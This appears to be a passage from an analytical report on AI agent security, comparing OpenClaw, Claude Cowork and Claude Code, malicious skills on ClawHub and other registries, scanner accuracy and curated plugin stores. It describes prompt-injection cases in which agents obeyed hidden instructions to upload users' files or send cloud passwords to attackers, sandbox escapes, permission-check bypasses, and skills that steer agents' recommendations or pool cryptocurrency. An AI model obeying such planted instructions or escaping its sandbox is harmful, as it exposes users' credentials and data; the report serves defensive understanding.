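Another option is to let the agent contact only listed addresses. NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of OpenClaw, does this and asks the operator about any address that isn't listed. The default list includes GitHub, Telegram and Anthropic's servers, according to Nvidia's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026).

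Anthropic learned from its own product that attackers can steal files through a listed address. Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers. Outside researchers showed that a file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the list. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting any key except the one it had issued for the session. NemoClaw's default list may have a similar weakness, since attackers can also open accounts on GitHub and Telegram.

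### Who sets the controls

OpenClaw's users set these controls themselves and can switch them off. A single command applies a preset called "yolo", which removes the approval prompts on the local machine. With a vendor-run agent, the company sets most of the limits and can change them for everyone at once. The customer can still have some control. Claude Code, for example, has a mode that skips its permission prompts.

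A careless user is usually safer with limits that someone else has set. Anthropic designed Cowork for office workers who can't be expected to judge whether a command is dangerous. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. The virtual machine can reach only the folders the user has chosen, and the user's passwords are kept outside it.

OpenClaw has comparable tools, but the user has to configure them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes rules at four levels (global, agent, session and tool), with a complicated order of precedence. A user can easily write a valid policy that permits more than they intended, and an automatic audit may miss the mistake because it has no access to the user's intent.

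An expert running self-hosted software can put the agent on a separate machine, remove tools it doesn't need, read the code and send a record of every action to a monitoring system. A vendor's design may prevent some of this. Cowork's virtual machine shut out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers, and Anthropic could offer those companies only event logs to retrieve afterwards. Anthropic also moved part of Cowork outside the virtual machine because start-up failures had made the product unusable. It made this decision on its customers' behalf, though it judged the effect on security to be minimal.

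Controls on the user's own computer can't restrain a malicious user, and a sandbox may even help one by protecting their machine from the agent's mistakes.

A vendor's local controls have the same problem. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes how the security firm Armadin gained full control inside the virtual machine of Cowork for Windows and removed its network restrictions. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host computer. That is a reasonable answer for an honest customer, whose computer is already compromised by then. But a malicious customer can always run code on their own computer, so the local restrictions can't be relied on to stop them, although the checks on Anthropic's servers still apply.

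### OpenClaw's record

OpenClaw's control panel is meant to be reachable only from the computer it runs on. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was open to the internet by default, but the project's documentation and the internet-scanning company Censys contradict this. People open the panel to the internet so they can use their agent from elsewhere.

In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, João Cruz of the security firm Bitsight describes how users weaken OpenClaw's protections. Typically, a user rents a cloud server, tries to open the control panel from home and gets an error message that names a setting that removes one of the protections. Other users put a relay program in front of OpenClaw, which makes every visitor appear to be local. OpenClaw still requires a password or token in most cases, but it accepted the single letter "a".

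In a post on X that Krebs on Security quoted, the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly warned that a misconfigured panel can reveal to an intruder every credential the agent uses and months of private messages. The intruder can also change what the agent shows its owner, which makes the intrusion harder to notice.

Counts of exposed installations vary widely. The figures below come from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Cruz, Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, the classification paper *ASTELD* (2026) and Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026).

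| Source | Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control panels identified by their page titles |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | All the different installations seen in 13 days on the default port |
| Infosecurity Magazine | February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard's count, spread over 28,663 internet addresses |
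| *ASTELD* | Late March | Over 500,000 | Other people's reports of live checks |
| Cyera | May | About 65,000 or 180,000 | Results from two different search engines for internet-connected devices |

The numbers don't show a reliable trend, because each source counted differently. Most of the exposed installations Censys found still required a token, so they were not necessarily open to anyone. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts the vulnerable share at 35.4%, while Infosecurity Magazine gives 63% for research by the same company. Even by the lowest figures, strangers could attack agents that had access to thousands of people's accounts.

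OpenClaw's code also had serious flaws. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April. The gateway accounted for 121, seven of them critical. Another 119 concerned the links to chat apps, where OpenClaw had recognised trusted senders by details that senders could change.

Seventy-seven advisories concerned the permission check itself. It identified commands by their text, so attackers could disguise a forbidden command by splitting it over two lines or running it through another program. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the deeper problem is that each part of OpenClaw determines separately whom to trust. An attacker can therefore combine several moderate flaws to achieve a complete takeover, and fixing one part doesn't remove the weakness in the others.

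Some flaws also affected careful users, such as those who had turned on a sandbox. In April Cyera reported four vulnerabilities. The worst, which Cyera rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity, was in OpenShell, one of the sandboxes that OpenClaw supports. The software checked a file's location before writing to it, and an attacker could use the gap between the two steps to redirect the write outside the sandbox.

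Steinberger argues that the number of reports exaggerates the problem. In a post on the OpenClaw site, he counted 1,309 between 10 January and 30 April, of which the project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of 109 reports marked critical, it closed 95. Some reports objected only that an agent given the ability to run commands could run them. The project was judging reports about its own software, but even by its own count it had 14 critical flaws in under four months.

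By September, OpenClaw's security had improved. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it under a programme that pairs the firm's engineers and OpenAI's models with the maintainers of open-source projects (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). The audit confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own account, reports that the developers fixed all the issues they could act on. One lesson was that an agent already running could keep using access its owner had revoked.

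OpenAI supports both the audit programme and OpenClaw, so it had an interest in a good result, though Trail of Bits is a separate company. The absence of critical flaws is encouraging, but it doesn't mean a default installation is safe, because a flaw is a departure from the intended design, and OpenClaw's design gives the agent a great deal of access.

OpenClaw 2.0 still left the sandbox off by default and stored passwords unencrypted on the user's machine, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register. Recent versions automatically send commands to a sandbox if one is running, but the user has to set it up first.

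OpenClaw runs without a sandbox by default, which weakens one of Steinberger's complaints about *Agents of Chaos*. In that paper, published in February, 20 researchers describe attacking six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger objects that they had disabled guardrails, given the agents broad access and left out the sandbox, then presented the failures as what users get from a default installation. He is right that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person and that sharing an agent with attackers is misuse.

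Turning the sandbox on by default, with a clear way to turn it off, would probably serve both experts and beginners better. There is a reason to leave it off, since many people install OpenClaw because it can use everything on their computer, and a sandbox takes much of that access away. But the default is only a minor inconvenience for experts, and it matters much more for the beginners whom the new installer is meant to attract.

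### Flaws in vendor-run agents

Agents from large companies have had similar problems. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a programmer downloaded a project to review, and a settings file in the project contained a command. Claude Code ran the command at start-up, before asking whether the programmer trusted the folder. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the answer before reading such settings.

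In July 2026, *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on attacks against several leading coding agents. The attacks exploited programs outside the sandbox that read what the agent had written inside it. A few days later, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Cowork could break out of its limits and reach files on a Mac, a problem Anthropic had only partially mitigated.

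Anthropic also tested whether an attacker could manipulate the agent through its user. In February 2026, one of its researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt's set-up steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud passwords and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Its training against prompt injection didn't help, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's files and network connections would have stopped the theft.

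Models resist injection better when the instructions come from elsewhere. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. That is a very good result for a single email, but less reassuring for an agent that reads strangers' messages every day, because attackers can keep trying.

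*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports a much worse result for QClaw, an OpenClaw variant, which carried out 113 of 205 test attacks, including 86% of those aimed at passwords and keys. The two results can't be compared directly, because the tests used different attacks and Gray Swan tested a model rather than a whole agent. An OpenClaw user who connects Opus 4.7 should get much of that model's resistance to attacks, but not the extra checks Anthropic builds into its own products.

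Most of these examples involve Anthropic's agents, partly because the company published an account of its own failures, so they are no reason to think its competitors' agents are safer. OpenClaw's much longer list of advisories doesn't prove that its code is worse, because anyone can inspect the code and finding a flaw in such a famous project helps a researcher's career. The agents differ most clearly in their defaults. At launch, Claude Code asked permission before writing files or running commands, and Cowork used a virtual machine, while OpenClaw still does neither by default.

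### Whether open code was repaired faster

Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer quickly because it was open. Outsiders certainly helped, and the security firm AISLE reports that its researchers were credited on 15 of the first 73 published advisories. Outsiders have also found flaws in closed agents, as Armadin did in Cowork, but public code makes flaws easier to find and lets the finder propose a fix.

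The known repair times are short. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker take over an installation if its owner clicked a malicious link. Researchers found it in late January, and the project fixed it before the details became public on 3 February. Cyera reported the four flaws it found in April, and the fixes were out by 23 April.

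For comparison, *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's role in finding software flaws, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' discoveries to software makers. The median time from report to fix was 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Fixes for Google's Chrome browser took 36 to 45 days in 2026, and 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder.

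OpenClaw's repairs were fast by these standards, but this is weak evidence that openness was the reason. Both OpenClaw cases were prominent, and a project tends to hurry when a flaw is about to become news. Chrome's code is also mostly open, so the comparison isn't between open and closed software. Anthropic describes how it fixed the flaws in Claude Code and Cowork but not how long each fix took. OpenClaw also had unusual help for an open project, including full-time maintainers from Tencent, engineers from Nvidia and security tools from OpenAI. A small agent project with equally open code and no sponsors might take much longer.

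A fix protects only the users who install it. On 3 February, when a fix for the malicious-link flaw was available, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) counted more than 17,500 exposed installations that were still vulnerable. The security firm Strobes noted that 78% of exposed control panels still used one of the project's older names, so they probably lacked recent patches. Cruz found people still installing new copies under the name Moltbot after the change to OpenClaw, although those versions could run without a password.

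Claude's web version runs its code on Anthropic's servers, so a fix there protects every customer immediately. People who host their own agents can be nearly as well protected if they install updates promptly, but many of those who left their control panels open to the internet evidently did not install them promptly.

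## Open registries of agent extensions: how malicious skills get in and how they are found

Almost anyone can publish a skill on an open registry. OpenClaw skills run with the agent's access to files, accounts and messages, so a malicious one can steal a user's passwords without exploiting a flaw in OpenClaw. This can happen even to users who install every OpenClaw update promptly.

### From upload to removal

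To share a skill on ClawHub, such as one that summarises YouTube videos, the author signs in with a GitHub account and uploads the files, with a description and a list of the passwords and permissions the skill needs. ClawHub keeps its own copy of the files and scans them. Since June 2026, according to OpenClaw, it has scanned each skill before it appears in the catalogue.

By November, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the scan included two outside scanners, Nvidia's SkillSpector and A.I.G from the Chinese company Tencent. Their findings go to ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, which uses a language model to check whether a skill's contents fit its stated purpose. A video summariser should stand out if it asks for the user's email password, which a skill for sorting email would have a good reason to request.

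The skill's page then shows a label. "Pass" means the audit found nothing above low risk, "Review" and "Warn" mean users should be increasingly cautious, and "Malicious" means nobody should install the skill. A separate risk level shows how much power the skill has when it works as intended. A harmless skill that publishes posts for its user might be labeled "Review" and have a medium risk level. OpenClaw warns that even a "Pass" doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe. Labels also don't help if nobody reads them, which can happen when an agent with the "Find Skills" extension chooses and installs a skill while its owner is doing something else.

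If a user notices something wrong later, they can report the skill. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that ClawHub may then hide the skill, hold back the author's future uploads or ban the account. Some bans happen automatically after a warning and a deadline. If the scan wrongly blocks a skill, its author can download the results, change the skill and upload a new version. ClawHub doesn't repair other people's skills, so a user who finds an ordinary bug has to tell the author.

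Removing a skill from ClawHub stops new downloads but doesn't clean the computers that already have it. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, describes early malicious skills that set up a scheduled task on the user's computer. The task kept the attacker connected after the user deleted the skill.

### Why plain instructions can do harm

Many skills contain no scripts and consist mainly of instructions in ordinary language. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found scripts in 44% of the skills on ClawHub and in 12% to 16% of those on other registries.

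A script can do harm the same way any malicious program can. For example, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) reports a skill called "math-calculator" whose script connected the user's computer to an attacker, who could then control it. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) traces nearly identical code to a malicious Python package. Security companies have years of experience with code like this.

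Instructions can get the agent to do the same harm with its own tools. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a skill that posed as a tool for preparing software for release. Without asking for approval, it gathered every file likely to contain passwords or keys and uploaded them to what it called the team's shared storage. An agent can do all of this with ordinary commands, so a virus scanner may find no malicious program. Writing such a skill also takes little technical knowledge.

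The usual prompt injection defences don't help much against malicious skills. They try to keep the user's instructions separate from outside material, such as a web page, that the agent should read but not obey. But a user installs a skill so that the agent will follow the skill's instructions. Etteib and colleagues point out that a malicious command in a skill sits among many legitimate ones and has the same authority.

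Liu and colleagues found 84% of the harmful elements in confirmed malicious skills in the instruction file and 8.5% in scripts. The most common element was a command to download and run a program from elsewhere, which attackers can write in the instructions. Attempts to manipulate or mislead the agent made up about a third of the total, so the 84% figure doesn't mean that most attacks worked through persuasion alone.

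Some skills also fetch new instructions from a website each time they run, so an agent may follow instructions that the scanner never checked. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its skill regularly downloads new instructions, so whoever runs the site, or anyone who broke into it, could take over the agents of its 1.5 million users. The paper doesn't accuse Moltbook of doing this.

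### ClawHub from February to June 2026

In February, the security software vendor Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov ran the audit with help from an OpenClaw agent and checked every finding. They identified 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

The campaign's skills looked like useful tools, including 111 for cryptocurrency and 57 for YouTube. Another 29 had names close to ClawHub's own, to catch people who mistyped that name. Their documentation listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program was the malware. On a Mac it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The six other malicious skills used different methods. One, disguised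 as a weather tool, sent the agent's settings file to an outside address.

Koi could do this audit without ClawHub's permission because anyone can download the registry's skills. The same openness let the attacker publish hundreds of near-copies. Removal was slow at first. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk reported on 5 February that at least eight skills they had confirmed as malicious were still available.

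ClawHub responded by checking every skill with VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. It first compared a digital fingerprint of the skill with VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal had no analysis of that skill, ClawHub uploaded the whole package, and a language model summarised what the files did. ClawHub approved skills that VirusTotal rated benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones from download. It also repeated the scan every day in case a harmless skill became malicious. OpenClaw's announcement acknowledged that the scan would not catch every threat, for example harmful instructions written in plain language.

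By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, some of them posing as security scanners. That number had more than doubled, but the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8% because ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

Unit 42 examined the registry from February to May and found five harmful skills that the new checks had not blocked. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the results in June. Two of the skills installed data-stealing programs on Macs, using almost the same lure as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's audit had passed one of them and given no verdict on the other. This is the most worrying finding because Koi had publicly described the lure three months earlier.

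Another of the five hid its malware from the scanners. The security company JFrog had exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

The remaining two skills made money from the agent's actions. One offered advice on banks and brokers but told the agent to recommend products through links that paid the skill's author, who could change the recommendations at any time. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to launch a new token. The organiser could buy the token cheaply before the launch and sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Those buyers could lose money even if they had never installed a skill.

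OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The deletions are some evidence that Unit 42 was right about the skills. Unit 42 doesn't estimate how many others remained beyond the five it found. Palo Alto Networks advertises its products, including one from Koi, alongside the findings, so its reports and Koi's no longer come from unconnected businesses.

In June ClawHub added SkillSpector and published the results for 67,453 skills. ClawScan rated 25,504 of them suspicious and only 206 malicious. All three of OpenClaw's scanners flagged just 468 of the same skills, though OpenClaw had expected them to agree on most. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. SkillSpector had flagged 14 of them, but three quarters of the suspicious ones. OpenClaw concludes that the tools detect different things. VirusTotal detects known malware, while SkillSpector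 flags risky capabilities and hidden instructions, which legitimate skills can also appear to have.

OpenClaw said in its June announcement that ClawScan weighs VirusTotal's results, among others, but the November documentation doesn't mention them in describing the audit. If ClawHub has stopped using VirusTotal, it has given up a scanner that had flagged most of the malicious skills.

### Copies and abandoned projects

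Scanning one registry doesn't protect people who get skills elsewhere, and attackers have moved between sites. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that began in July with supposedly improved versions of popular skills for coding agents. The original account is gone, but on 26 November the security company AIR still found the malware in 487 public projects on GitHub. Most were copies of other projects, but twenty belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen login to add the malware to them. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one malicious copy had passed three security scans and was still on the registry Skills.sh.

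An author can also wait before adding anything harmful. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covers research by Zenity Labs, part of another security company, on attackers who cloned existing skills and later added code to steal passwords. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims is probably lower, since Snyk's researchers warn that people can inflate download counts. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a skill is safe.

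Skills.sh and another registry, SkillsDirectory, have a weakness that ClawHub mostly avoids. Their entries point to projects on GitHub, and their installation tools download the files from there. If a project's owner changes their GitHub username, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put a different project at the same address. The registry's unchanged entry then leads to the stranger's files.

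Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned projects that a stranger could have taken over in this way. In total, 121 skills depended on these projects, 77 listed on Skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. The typical skill at risk on Skills.sh had only 25 downloads, but one had 2,032. The researchers registered the old usernames to keep attackers from using them, and told the registries. They tested only projects with at least five stars on GitHub, so there may be more vulnerable projects.

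The researchers recommended that registries store and distribute the skills themselves, as ClawHub does. This gives the registry's owner more control, but it ensures that users receive the same files the scanner examined. It doesn't protect against a skill that fetches its instructions from a website. Central storage also creates risks: the researchers found that ClawHub's servers were exposing publishers' email addresses, which its website doesn't display.

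### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about 0.1% to 17%, and scanners flag up to almost half. The table compares the main counts.

| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Result | Sells security products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | All 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills checked by a researcher | 341 (11.9%) | Yes |
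| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, nearly all from ClawHub | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Harmful behaviour seen in a test and confirmed by two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) | No |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 from LobeHub, ClawHub and Skills.sh | Flagged skills that two reviewers judged malicious | 131 (0.10%) | No |
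| OpenClaw | 67,453 on ClawHub | ClawScan's automatic verdict of "malicious" | 206 (0.31%) | No, but it runs ClawHub |

The highest figures for malicious skills count every skill that a scanner flagged. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, the registries' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. These rates aren't directly comparable because each registry used different tools. ClawHub combined VirusTotal with a language model, while SkillsDirectory relied on more than 50 fixed rules. When the researchers ran a Cisco scanner on both ClawHub and Skills.sh, it flagged 16.7% and 14.0% of skills respectively, a much smaller gap than the registries' own scanners produced.

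The tools also give different results for the same skill. Five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

Holzbauer and colleagues compared flagged skills with the projects they came from to find out how many alarms were justified. A skill that reads passwords looks alarming by itself but makes sense inside a well-documented password manager. The researchers began with skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had rated as serious risks. Of the 2,887 cases they could check from a random sample, only 15 still looked suspicious.

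That is 0.52% of the flagged cases, not of all skills. The figure doesn't cover ClawHub, because the researchers left out its skills, which have no linked GitHub project to compare. The check was also fairly shallow, covering at most three program files per project and 100 lines of each. An attacker could also copy a respectable project to make a malicious skill look normal, as the fake "improved" skills did. Two reviewers looked at 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them benign, which supports the main finding, though the sample is small. The study is good evidence that most scanner alarms are false, but it is not a reliable measure of how many attacks exist.

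In a stricter test, Liu and colleagues searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and watched what it did. Two researchers then examined the 762 cases of suspicious activity by hand and confirmed 157 skills as malicious. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them. The team treats the removals as independent confirmation, though a cautious registry might remove a reported skill without investigating it closely.

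The figure of 0.16% is a lower bound, because each test lasted only 60 seconds. In a follow-up review of a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% turned out to be attacks that the test had missed. If that rate held for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, there would be about 80 more malicious skills. Most of the others in the sample contained code that would run only when triggered, so a one-minute test couldn't show what it would do.

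Reviewers don't always agree on what counts as malicious. Etteib and colleagues had two people examine 359 flagged skills. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as tools for attacking or testing other systems and 27 as false alarms, but the other 121 remained in dispute. Reviewers with a stricter standard could have reported many more malicious skills from the same set. On ClawHub alone, Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 malicious skills out of 30,228.

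The date of a count also affects the result, because a few prolific attackers can change the total within days. One campaign accounted for 335 of Koi's 341 skills, and one attacker for 54% of those that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from several sites and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. A count taken during such a burst will be higher than one taken after the registry has deleted the skills. This probably explains part of the drop on ClawHub from Koi's 12% to the later figures of well under 1%. Scanning may explain some of it too, but the studies' methods differ too much for anyone to separate the two causes.

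Some percentages seem to combine numbers from different dates. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites Cisco for the claim that ClawHavoc planted more than 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. That percentage implies a total of about 4,000 skills, which is how many ClawHub had at the start of February. But when Koi counted 824 malicious skills, ClawHub had over 10,700 in total.

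Companies with products to sell have generally reported higher shares of malicious skills than university researchers have. Besides Koi and Snyk, the antivirus company Bitdefender reported about 17% for the first weeks, according to Unit 42. These companies benefit when people worry about skills, but they also examined ClawHub early, during its worst period, and Koi published the names of all 341 skills so that others could check them. Snyk counted malicious skills separately from merely vulnerable ones. It found a critical security issue in 13.4% of skills, seven times the share it confirmed as malicious, so the 13.4% figure is not a malware rate.

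University researchers can also have a stake in the results, since many are presenting their own detectors. Etteib and colleagues report that their tool caught 62 of 65 malicious skills, while SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10. The skills came from those their own study had flagged, which favours their tool. In their laboratory test, where they knew which skills contained planted attacks, the tool caught just over half.

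### What an alarm is worth

Even a very good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. If a registry has 20,000 skills and 200 of them (1%) are malicious, a scanner that catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will catch 190 malicious skills and miss 10. It will also flag 990 of the 19,800 harmless skills, so only 190 of its 1,180 alarms, about 16%, will be correct.

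The result depends heavily on the share of malicious skills, even if the scanner stays the same:

| Malicious share of 20,000 skills | Caught | Missed | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, about Koi's first result | 2,280 | 120 | 880 | 72% |
| 1% | 190 | 10 | 990 | 16% |
| 0.16%, the result of Liu and colleagues | 30 | 2 | 998 | 3% |

If a registry drives attackers away, a larger share of its alarms will therefore be false. The lack of an alarm is more informative for users. In the 1% example, only 10 of the 18,820 skills that pass the scan are malicious, or about one in 1,900, compared with one in 100 before the scan. These figures assume that attackers don't adapt, but they can revise a blocked skill and upload it again, and the scan results that help honest authors fix false alarms can also help attackers evade the scanner.

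Real scanners are also less consistent than the one in the example. Guo and colleagues tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they generated themselves and ran to confirm that the attacks worked. The best tool designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks that used harmful code but did far worse on harmful instructions. VirusTotal ranked near the bottom on the full set but at the top on the malicious skills collected from the internet. Most of those came from one well-known campaign, so a scanner could do well by recognising it. A vendor that tests only on such skills could accurately report an excellent score for a product that misses new kinds of attack.

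A registry that blocked all 1,180 flagged skills in the example would stop 190 attacks but also shut out 990 harmless skills, many of them probably from volunteers who would not bother to appeal. ClawHub blocks only the skills it classifies as malicious and leaves suspicious ones available with a warning. This leaves the choice to users, and experts can read the instructions for themselves. But in June ClawHub had more than 120 suspicious skills for every malicious one, and people who see so many warnings may well stop reading them, as Claude Code users did with approval prompts.

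A second check on the flagged skills would help. If it were as accurate as the first scanner and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 180 malicious and 50 harmless skills on the list, so nearly four in five of the remaining skills would be malicious. It would also clear about 10 malicious skills that the first scanner had caught. Such checks are cheap. Holzbauer and colleagues paid about a cent per skill to compare skills with their source projects, and Etteib and colleagues spent an estimated $34 to have a language model judge parts of nearly 135,000 skills.

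A list of 230 flagged skills is also short enough for people to review by hand before the registry publishes the skills, which would make an open registry more like a curated store. The 20 or so malicious skills that got past both checks would still reach users, and a sandbox would limit the harm only for those who had turned it on. People disagree about whether the law should require registries to do this review.

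## Curated stores: what review before publication achieves

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a directory of extensions for their agents and check submissions before listing them. Many of these extensions are plugins, which are packages that can contain skills, a connection to an outside service, or both. The connection runs through an MCP server, a program that offers the agent tools such as "search notes" and usually runs on the developer's machines. A store can copy and scan a skill, but it can test a developer's server only from the outside, which limits what a review can find.

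### From submission to removal

Suppose a small company wants to let ChatGPT users search the notes they store with the company. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company must first verify its business identity, and OpenAI rejects plugins submitted under an unverified name. The company then uploads the plugin and proves that it controls the server's web address by placing a code there. Automated checks examine the plugin's descriptions, skills and tools, and the company must fix some kinds of problem before it can continue.

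OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* also asks the company submitting a plugin for a test account with sample data, a video, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should decline, such as a request to transfer $100. Trying the plugin with this material is a good way for a reviewer to find out whether it works, but a weaker test for malice, because a server can recognise the reviewer's account and behave well only there. OpenAI says that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so a person may not look at every plugin.

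After approval, the company decides when to publish. Most users will find the plugin only if they search for it or follow a link, since OpenAI puts few plugins on the directory's main pages.

Anthropic calls listed MCP servers "connectors", and its checks on them are lighter. It accepts connectors from anyone on a paid Claude plan, scans them automatically and by default lists them with a "Community" label. It selects some of the most useful for closer review, in which a person tests each tool, and gives those that pass a "Verified" label. Anthropic warns that even verification "isn't a security audit". Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools can do as much as those of any other connector with the same permissions. The Community part of the directory works much as ClawHub does, with an automatic scan and a warning.

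Anthropic is stricter about plugins, which it takes from the developer's GitHub repository. According to Anthropic, every version goes through a security scan, and a reviewer reads any version that the scan holds back. By default, a reviewer also publishes each version that passes, though Anthropic doesn't promise that the reviewer reads the code first. In its FAQ, Anthropic calls the ordinary check "basic automated review".

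An extension can change after it passes, and the two companies treat changes differently depending on where they happen.

| What the developer changes | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A skill in a plugin | The new version needs a new review | The new version needs a new scan, and the old one stays up until then |
| The description of a tool on the developer's server | The old description stays until the new one passes an automated check | The developer makes the change without resubmitting |
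| The code behind that tool | The change takes effect at once | The change takes effect at once |

The code on the server is the weak point in both directories. If an attacker breaks into the notes company's server and copies every note to another address, the tool's description stays the same. OpenAI scans listed servers daily, but it may miss the change because it compares the tools' definitions and keeps no copy of the code behind them.

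Both companies also act on problems they learn about after publication. OpenAI reviews users' reports and can remove a plugin without notice. Anthropic can remove software "at any time for any reason". Developers can appeal, but neither company commits to a deadline for deciding appeals. When a developer withdraws a plugin from Anthropic's directory, people who installed it stop getting updates and may lose their copy. If the same happens when Anthropic removes a harmful plugin, its removals do more than ClawHub's, which leave installed copies in place.

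### What the rules forbid besides malware

Many of the rules protect the user's data. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid plugins from collecting passwords, health records, card details or government ID numbers, and from requesting the full conversation "just in case". Anthropic bans software that extracts data from Claude's memory or from the user's chat history and files. It also bans hidden instructions, as well as skills that tell Claude to fetch new instructions from elsewhere. Moltbook's skill would break the rule against fetching instructions.

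Other rules forbid developers from manipulating the agent's choices, for example by writing a plugin description that instructs the model to prefer that plugin over another. This matters more for agents than for phones, because the description is written partly for a program that may act on it without anyone's approval.

Both companies also exclude whole types of legitimate software. Neither allows extensions that transfer money or cryptocurrency or that show ads. OpenAI doesn't allow plugins to sell subscriptions or other digital products, and it rejects unofficial connectors to other companies' services. It also expects plugins to do something its products can't already do, which may keep out some competitors. Anthropic excludes most tools that generate images, video or audio with AI.

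These rules would probably have kept out the two ClawHub skills that made money from agents' actions, since one worked like advertising and the other moved cryptocurrency. A malware scanner might pass both, so the broader rules help here. But the rules also mean that someone who wants an agent to pay the rent can't find a plugin for it in either directory.

These rules determine what the store recommends, but users can still install some excluded tools themselves. People can add a connector to Claude if they have its address, and OpenAI tells developers of some ineligible plugins to let users install them manually in the desktop version of Codex, its coding agent.

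### Rule-breaking in OpenAI's earlier stores

Researchers have repeatedly found software in OpenAI's stores that broke the company's published rules. *LLM Platform Security* (2023) examined the first ChatGPT plugins in June 2023. OpenAI did not let developers charge for plugins at the time, but one called PlaylistAI sent users to a payment page and mentioned the payment in its description. Several others put instructions to ChatGPT in their responses, which OpenAI also prohibited.

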